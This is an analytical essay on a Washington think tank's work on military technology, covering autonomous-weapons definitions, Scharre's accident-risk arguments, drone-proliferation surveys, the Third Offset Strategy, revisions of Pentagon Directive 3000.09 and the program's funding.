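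Other advocates of a ban had a more basic objection to attacks without human judgment or control. Horowitz and Scharre say that the scholar Peter Asaro read existing law as implicitly requiring human judgment in every individual decision to kill. Heyns and the campaign group Article 36 thought that people ought to weigh civilian lives against military gain, even if a machine could do it lawfully, because this is a moral judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) likewise objected to weapons without meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

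The disagreement is over the words "individual attacks". The CNAS components concern a decision to use a weapon, and one decision could cover attacks that the commander never sees. An officer who launches a Harpy toward an area with enemy radars and no civilians could satisfy all three components, but Human Rights Watch could still object that nobody had judged the particular strike. Horowitz and Scharre's paper clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, because they declined to say whether meaningful control should be a new legal principle or only a way of designing weapons to comply with existing law.

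### Scharre's case about accidents

Scharre (2016) moved the argument from law to safety in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He assumes that an autonomous weapon can follow the laws of war under most conditions, and examines what happens when it fails. His central concept is damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the weapon's ammunition, speed and range, the kind of target it attacks, and how quickly someone can step in.

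He illustrated this by returning to the radar-hunting weapons and adding two imaginary drones that carry several missiles. In his example, all four weapons have the same seeker, which mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones. The operator of a HARM sees the error and stops firing. A Harpy destroys at most one wrong target. A drone that needs approval for each strike may also make one mistake before its controller intervenes, but a fully autonomous drone can keep attacking friendly radars until it runs out of missiles. Every drone of the same model would probably have the same flaw, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

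Scharre concedes that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons under human control. But if a supervised drone hits one wrong target when it fails and an autonomous one hits six, the autonomous drone does less harm on average only if it fails less than a sixth as often. His argument is strongest about the worst case, because an army might survive regular small errors more easily than a single day on which its whole fleet attacks its own side.

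A reusable autonomous drone could also start a war. While patrolling a disputed area during a crisis, it could attack a legitimate type of target when its government wanted no shooting. Nobody sends a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot come back and launching it is already a decision to use force.

### Why testing would not be enough

Scharre draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to explain why he expects failures. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that no designer foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off the next, people have no time to work out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal, a closed valve and a valve stuck open led to a partial meltdown. The crucial failures took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck valve.

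Software has similar problems. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, which at that rate would still leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s crossed the international date line, a situation no test had covered, and all their onboard computers failed.

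His main military example is the Patriot air defense system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The system for recognizing friendly aircraft failed, and the operator trusted the computer and approved the shot, which killed the crew. Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April, a false missile track led another operator to bring a battery to "ready", apparently without realizing that it was in automatic mode and would fire. It fired and killed a US Navy pilot. These mistakes accounted for two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

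Scharre argues that human operators kept these errors from becoming the mass killing of friendly forces that a fully autonomous Patriot might have caused. He is probably right that people stopped the shooting sooner, but the case is less favorable to human control than he suggests. A human approved the first shot, and the precautions that followed did not prevent the second. Scharre accepts part of this, and says that without training and a culture of questioning the machine, a person is in the loop "in name only".

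In war, opponents also try to hack or trick a weapon, and they do not share their software. Scharre feared a "flash war", in which the autonomous systems of two countries react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. Something similar happened to stocks in May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but no outside authority can halt a battle.

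Scharre preferred to combine people and machines. He separated three jobs that a human may do: operating the weapon, making the moral judgment, and acting as a fail-safe. Over Serbia in April 1999, an American crew was guiding a missile toward a suspected radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church. They steered the missile into an empty field. Scharre thought automation could take over the steering and leave the other two jobs to people. The C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, already worked roughly this way. The computer aimed and kept its fire clear of friendly aircraft, and a person verified each target.

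Scharre also pointed to chess, where teams of humans and computers could at the time beat computers alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, a possibility he raised in a footnote. This weakens the case for the human as operator more than the case for the human as fail-safe, because chess has fixed rules and does not involve the risk of hitting a building such as a church.

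Scharre wanted militaries to accept autonomous weapons only where the need was "quite high", doubted that weapons aimed at people had much military use, and urged countries to agree on rules for them, but he did not call for a ban. Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* that a former Pentagon official who had helped set the policy now warned that such weapons could be uncontrollable.

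### The missing final report and the talks in Geneva

According to both 2015 papers, the project would publish a final report late that year, but CNAS seems never to have published one. Scharre's report of February 2016 lists only the three earlier papers in the series. The project's CNAS page names no final report either, even though it mentions a diplomatic decision from 2016 and so was updated after the deadline. Scharre and Sayler (2016) published another brief that April, which explains how existing weapons use autonomy and how fully autonomous ones would differ.

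The project had promised to cover law, morality and ethics, but the February 2015 paper postponed those questions, and Scharre deliberately left them out of his 2016 report. Horowitz discussed them outside the CNAS series, in an academic essay, *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), on whether autonomous weapons raise ethical problems that other weapons do not.

The project did take a clear position on diplomacy. Scharre and Horowitz thought demanding a treaty before anyone understood the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse", and Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler urged the CCW countries to keep talking in 2015, above all about technical questions. The countries met again that April and agreed in 2016 to set up a formal group of governmental experts.

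The talks moved slowly. In November 2023 the CCW countries told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an international instrument by the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Any such instrument would have to distinguish autonomous weapons from homing missiles, as Scharre and Horowitz tried to do in 2015.

### Proliferated Drones

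The program's other project on robotic weapons, Proliferated Drones, dealt mostly with remotely piloted aircraft. It ran for two years and produced a technology primer, a study of foreign views, a war-game report, a database and a survey. It ended in June 2017 with *Drone Proliferation*. In it, Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues (2017) thank FitzGerald, by then at the Senate, for leading the project and say that they drew on "many of his ideas and insights".

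They counted more than 30 countries that had or were developing armed drones, and at least 90 that had unarmed ones. They argued that American export limits had not stopped the spread of armed drones, because China had sold them to nine countries, including Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Pakistan. They wanted the United States to sell more drones to close allies that accepted rules for using them, and to be more open about its own drone strikes. They admitted that selling more drones conflicted with another American aim, slowing their spread.

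FitzGerald helped to write the project's most original piece of research. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017), in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, tested whether people judge a military clash differently when nobody is in the cockpit. Everyone read about a territorial dispute, and chance determined whether the aircraft in their version were drones or had pilots. They then said whether they approved of three actions:

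- sending their own country's aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50 percent chance of losing them
- shooting down the other country's aircraft there
- shooting down the opponent's next military plane, with or without a pilot, after losing one of their own

CNAS put these questions to 259 Americans and 263 Indians recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. It also found 656 "experts" through email, the web and social media. An AFCEA news item, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, gives different percentages without identifying which group they describe.

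| Percent who approved | US public: drone | US public: crewed | AFCEA: drone | AFCEA: crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send own aircraft | almost 52 | about 42 | almost 70 | 38 |
| Shoot down the other side's | 72 | 45 | 71 | 58 |
| Retaliate after a loss | 23 | 64 | 23 | 67 |

The figure of about 42 percent is probably wrong. It comes from the statement that support for sending aircraft "dropped by 10 percent" when they had pilots. With about 130 Americans in each group, a difference would have to be about 12 points to be statistically significant. Yet Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald call the 10-point drop significant and the largest in any of their samples, and describe the 27-point gap on shooting aircraft down as "much smaller". If they meant that support dropped *to* 10 percent, the gap would be 42 points, which would fit all these statements.

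AFCEA's numbers probably describe the experts. The experts answered the retaliation question almost exactly as the American public did, and including the Indian respondents would have raised the 23 percent, because they were much more willing to retaliate over a drone. The size of the American preference for sending drones is therefore uncertain, but all three groups preferred sending them.

The Indian results also limit how far the other findings apply. Indian respondents made little distinction between drones and crewed aircraft when deciding whether to shoot one down or retaliate, and neither difference was statistically significant. The three researchers suggest that long experience of clashes over Kashmir may explain this, but the survey did not test that.

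The survey has other limits. Mechanical Turk users tend to be younger and more liberal than the public. The experts chose to take part, and 48 percent of them had served in the military. Respondents did not have to bear the consequences of their answers, and a government in a crisis has more options than approving or rejecting one proposal.

Based on these answers, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald expected drones to cause more incursions and more shootdowns, but less escalation after each. Total escalation could therefore rise or fall. If the American answers are rough odds of retaliation, 64 percent is about 2.8 times 23 percent, so drones could nearly triple the number of shootdowns and the number of retaliations would stay about the same.

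Catalano Ewers and colleagues recommended that the government use war games to study the problem. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg later ran such games as experiments, with national security professionals as players. Teams that lost a drone showed more restraint than teams that lost an aircraft with people aboard. The games are better evidence about retaliation than the survey because players had to argue with one another and choose among several responses. But every game began after an aircraft had been lost, so the games could not show how many more aircraft governments would send, or shoot down, once they had drones.

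## How much did the program influence Washington's debate on military AI?

CNAS probably influenced the Pentagon's thinking about robots and AI in these years, but most of the evidence concerns people and papers outside FitzGerald's program. The paper CNAS credits most often for this is "20YY", which Robert Work and Shawn Brimley published in January 2014.

### "20YY" and the Third Offset Strategy

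An offset strategy uses technology to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers. Brimley (2014) explained the idea to a House subcommittee that December in *The Third Offset Strategy*. For most of history, most shots missed, so commanders needed large forces. In the early Cold War, the United States relied instead on nuclear weapons, which hardly need accuracy. By the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear force and had about three times as many conventional weapons, and the Pentagon turned to guided munitions, which correct their course in flight.

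By 2014 other countries, above all China, had guided munitions too. Brimley thought planners had to ask how to defeat an enemy whose weapons were as accurate as America's, and he suspected robots would be a critical part of the answer.

"20YY" had already made that case. In a War on the Rocks article introducing the report, Scharre and Brimley (2014) expected unmanned and autonomous systems to dominate war whether or not the United States moved first, because commercial companies were driving the technology. They thought cheap machines could fight in swarms that keep working after losing some of their members, and that enemies would waste expensive missiles on them. People would still direct the mission and authorize strikes, while the machines coordinated their own movements.

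Work became deputy secretary of defense that spring. In September, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said he had asked Work to develop a third offset strategy. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, lists the five building blocks that Work settled on:

- autonomous deep-learning systems, which find patterns in data and can react faster than people, for instance to a cyber attack
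- human-machine collaboration, in which a computer helps a person make decisions
- assisted human operations, in which wearable electronics and similar equipment help a person fight
- advanced human-machine combat teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed vehicles operate together
- network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, which share data and attack targets that people have chosen

The last item, semi-autonomous weapons, was more cautious than the strategy's reputation suggests, because Directive 3000.09 already allowed such weapons to go through the ordinary approval process. The Pentagon also budgeted cautiously, proposing $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for teams of people and machines. The first year's $3.6 billion was about 0.6 percent of the defense budget.

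### Did the strategy come from the paper?

Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder and former chief executive of the center, called "20YY" the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset in her foreword to *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018). FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler made much the same claim in CNAS's memorial volume, *In Celebration of the Mind & Ideas of Shawn Brimley*. Both tributes came from colleagues after Brimley died of cancer in January 2018, so one would not expect either to be skeptical.

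Brimley was warier of such praise. His co-author Jerry Hendrix recalls in the memorial volume citing "20YY" in a draft of "Building the Future Force" as an example of good forecasting. Brimley cut the passage and told him, "I can either be an author on this paper, or one of its subjects". Hendrix restored the passage in a milder form.

Sadler, a Navy captain writing in a military journal, instead traces the five building blocks to two Pentagon studies from 2015, a Defense Science Board study on autonomy and a long-range research planning program. He does not mention "20YY". The CNAS account could still be true, because Hagel announced the planning program only after Work had taken office. Work could have arrived with the idea and used the studies to test it and fill in the details.

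The idea was also older than CNAS. Brimley and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Michael Vickers for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range forecasting office. Vickers argued that guided weapons would spread until large states had to fight each other on equal terms, and the office ran a series of war games on the problem. When Work argued for the Third Offset at a CNAS conference in December 2015, he quoted the same prediction, made in 1993 by the office's director, Andrew Marshall. "20YY" added robotics to this earlier Pentagon thinking.

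It is documented that Work published a vision of robotic war at CNAS and then pursued a similar one in office. Writing the paper plausibly sharpened his ideas and gave other officials something to read, but he would have taken his views to the Pentagon even if CNAS had not published them.

FitzGerald contributed little to this. Work and Brimley wrote "20YY" and thanked him for comments. Four months earlier, he had published "Game Changers" with Brimley and Sayler. They had hoped it would spur further work, but in the memorial essay FitzGerald and Sayler were "not sure if that was true for anyone else". The two thought their description of the problem had lasted well but that their recommendations, "frankly, were not as compelling".

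They also describe a disagreement among the three authors. Brimley thought the Pentagon mainly needed a better defense strategy. FitzGerald believed the Pentagon could not carry out even the right strategy without deeper changes to itself and its suppliers. The Third Offset addressed the problem as Brimley saw it.

FitzGerald and Sayler point out that the 2018 National Defense Strategy contains arguments like theirs. But Hagel, Work and Carter had been making such arguments for years by then, so the resemblance doesn't show where the Pentagon got them.

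Formal citations are no stronger evidence of influence. In his 2014 testimony, Brimley cited "20YY" and two of Scharre's reports on battlefield robots, but nothing that FitzGerald's program had published. Brimley was a CNAS executive, so his citing CNAS papers shows only that the center could get a hearing in Congress, not that Congress acted on its work.

Carter's reforms had several sources as well. Brimley quotes an essay on keeping the technological edge that Carter published in 2000, seven years before CNAS was founded. FitzGerald's "Future Foundry" criticized Carter's reforms for not addressing the Pentagon's systemic problems, which suggests that FitzGerald did not see the reforms as his own program.

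### From CNAS to Congress and the Pentagon

FitzGerald had more direct power after he left CNAS. *CNAS Senior Fellow Ben FitzGerald Named Professional Staff Member* (Urwitz, 2017) announced on 24 March 2017 that he would work on acquisition policy and the defense industry for the Senate Armed Services Committee, under its Republican chairman, John McCain. Brimley, a Democrat, helped arrange the move.

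By 2018 FitzGerald was directing strategy and design in the Pentagon's acquisition office. CNAS (2019) calls him the lead official for reorganizing the former Office of Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and describes the reorganization as the largest such change since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which restructured the military's chain of command.

But Congress had already decided on the reorganization. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017, which became law in December 2016, replaced the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics with two under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment, effective 1 February 2018. FitzGerald was still at CNAS when the law passed, so the decision to split the old office was not his, although he could influence how the new ones worked.

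CNAS also credits him with writing legislation and with acquisition policy that included "the creation of new acquisition pathways", which sounds like the additional pathway proposed in "Future Foundry". But the announcement doesn't name the pathways or the laws, and Congress had ordered a faster route for prototypes in 2015, a year before "Future Foundry" appeared. He probably still brought the report's ideas to the job. All of this concerns how the Pentagon buys things, and relates only indirectly to the debate on military AI.

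According to the memorial volume, Sayler went to a Pentagon office that supported analysis for the Third Offset, and then to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. There she wrote a *Defense Primer*, a short guide to American policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The service's analysts have to stay neutral, so she could bring Congress the program's expertise but not its recommendations.

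### Who wrote and rewrote Directive 3000.09?

CNAS's ideas on autonomous weapons initially came from the Pentagon. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to a biography published by the USCC, a congressional commission on China. Carter, then deputy secretary, signed it more than a year before Scharre joined the center. The definitions Scharre later wrote with Horowitz refined that policy.

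The law professor Matthew Waxman (2014), in *New CNAS Program on Autonomous Weapons*, recommended watching the Ethical Autonomy project because CNAS had "such strong links" to the Defense Department. He was right about the links, but they make the program's influence hard to measure, because a think tank fellow who agrees with the department may have persuaded its officials or may have been one himself.

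Horowitz is the clearest link between the project and a later decision. He became the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy and led the 2023 revision of the directive, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon releases long awaited refresh policy autonomy weapon systems*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) called it the first major update since 2012.

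The revision was "major" more in the amount of rewriting than in policy changes. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count. It added the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for determining which weapons need senior review, and a working group to help with the reviews, but no major new limits on developing the weapons. Horowitz, a co-director of a CNAS project, had the chance to rewrite the policy but mostly preserved it. He called the revision "not a major policy change", and it did not adopt the plainer terms that he and Scharre had proposed in 2015.

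President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). He wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later, worried that rushed testing would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. Scharre had made a similar case about accidents and hacking ten years earlier, but Gallego cites only the directive and the memorandum.

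In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official responded to such concerns by saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong, because the directive lets senior officials approve fully autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz had tried to clear up this confusion in 2015. Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update to the definitions in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

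The deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September. Three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the directive's senior review as a current requirement, so either the update was late or it had kept the review. Wood and Hamilton worried that testing an AI system can take longer than developing its next version, and suggested placing legal and military advisers inside defense companies so that systems could be reviewed during development.

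In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, a phrase taken from the 2012 directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passes in that form, the phrase would be the most lasting mark on policy by anyone discussed here, but Scharre's group drafted the directive before he worked at CNAS.

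### The program after FitzGerald

CNAS made AI a named focus of the program only after FitzGerald left. On 17 July 2017, Urwitz (2017) announced in *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* that Scharre would take over and that the program would study the policy implications of AI, autonomy and other emerging technologies. Gregory Allen joined as an adjunct fellow to work on AI and international security.

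Scharre went on to write two widely read books, *Army of None* on autonomous weapons and *Four Battlegrounds* on AI and national power, and has testified before both armed services committees. He later became the center's director of studies. Under later directors, the program has also worked on semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology, much of it in connection with China. FitzGerald built the program that Scharre inherited, but its reputation on AI is due far more to Scharre, who had been studying autonomy in a separate initiative.

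### Who paid for the work?

Some sponsors of the center's research on military technology had a stake in the subject. In *While We Can*, Brimley (2015) thanks the defense company DRS Technologies for funding working groups that helped him decide what the paper should cover. He argues that the United States must restore its technological lead, which would mean more business for companies like DRS. William Lynn, the company's chief executive, wrote the foreword with Flournoy and endorsed the recommendations. Lynn had also co-led the task force behind FitzGerald's "Creative Disruption". FitzGerald only reviewed a draft of Brimley's paper. The Ethical Autonomy project had a more neutral sponsor, the MacArthur Foundation.

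Critics object to the center's funding as a whole. In 2020, Ben Freeman of the Center for International Policy, a think tank critical of military spending, ranked American think tanks by the total money they had received from the US government and defense contractors. CNAS came second, behind RAND. CNAS publishes a list of its donors and says that it keeps sole editorial control over its research. It also states in its reports that it "does not take institutional positions", which leaves authors free to disagree with one another. These policies don't prevent a sponsor from influencing which questions get studied, as DRS was in a position to do by paying for the working groups.

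By March 2019, when FitzGerald returned to CNAS as an adjunct fellow, he had acquired a business interest of his own. He was a partner at Lupa, a private investment firm, and was in charge of its investments in technology with security implications.

FitzGerald's main proposals at CNAS are hard to see as a favor to the large contractors, because he wanted the Pentagon to rely less on the very expensive weapons that earn them much of their money.
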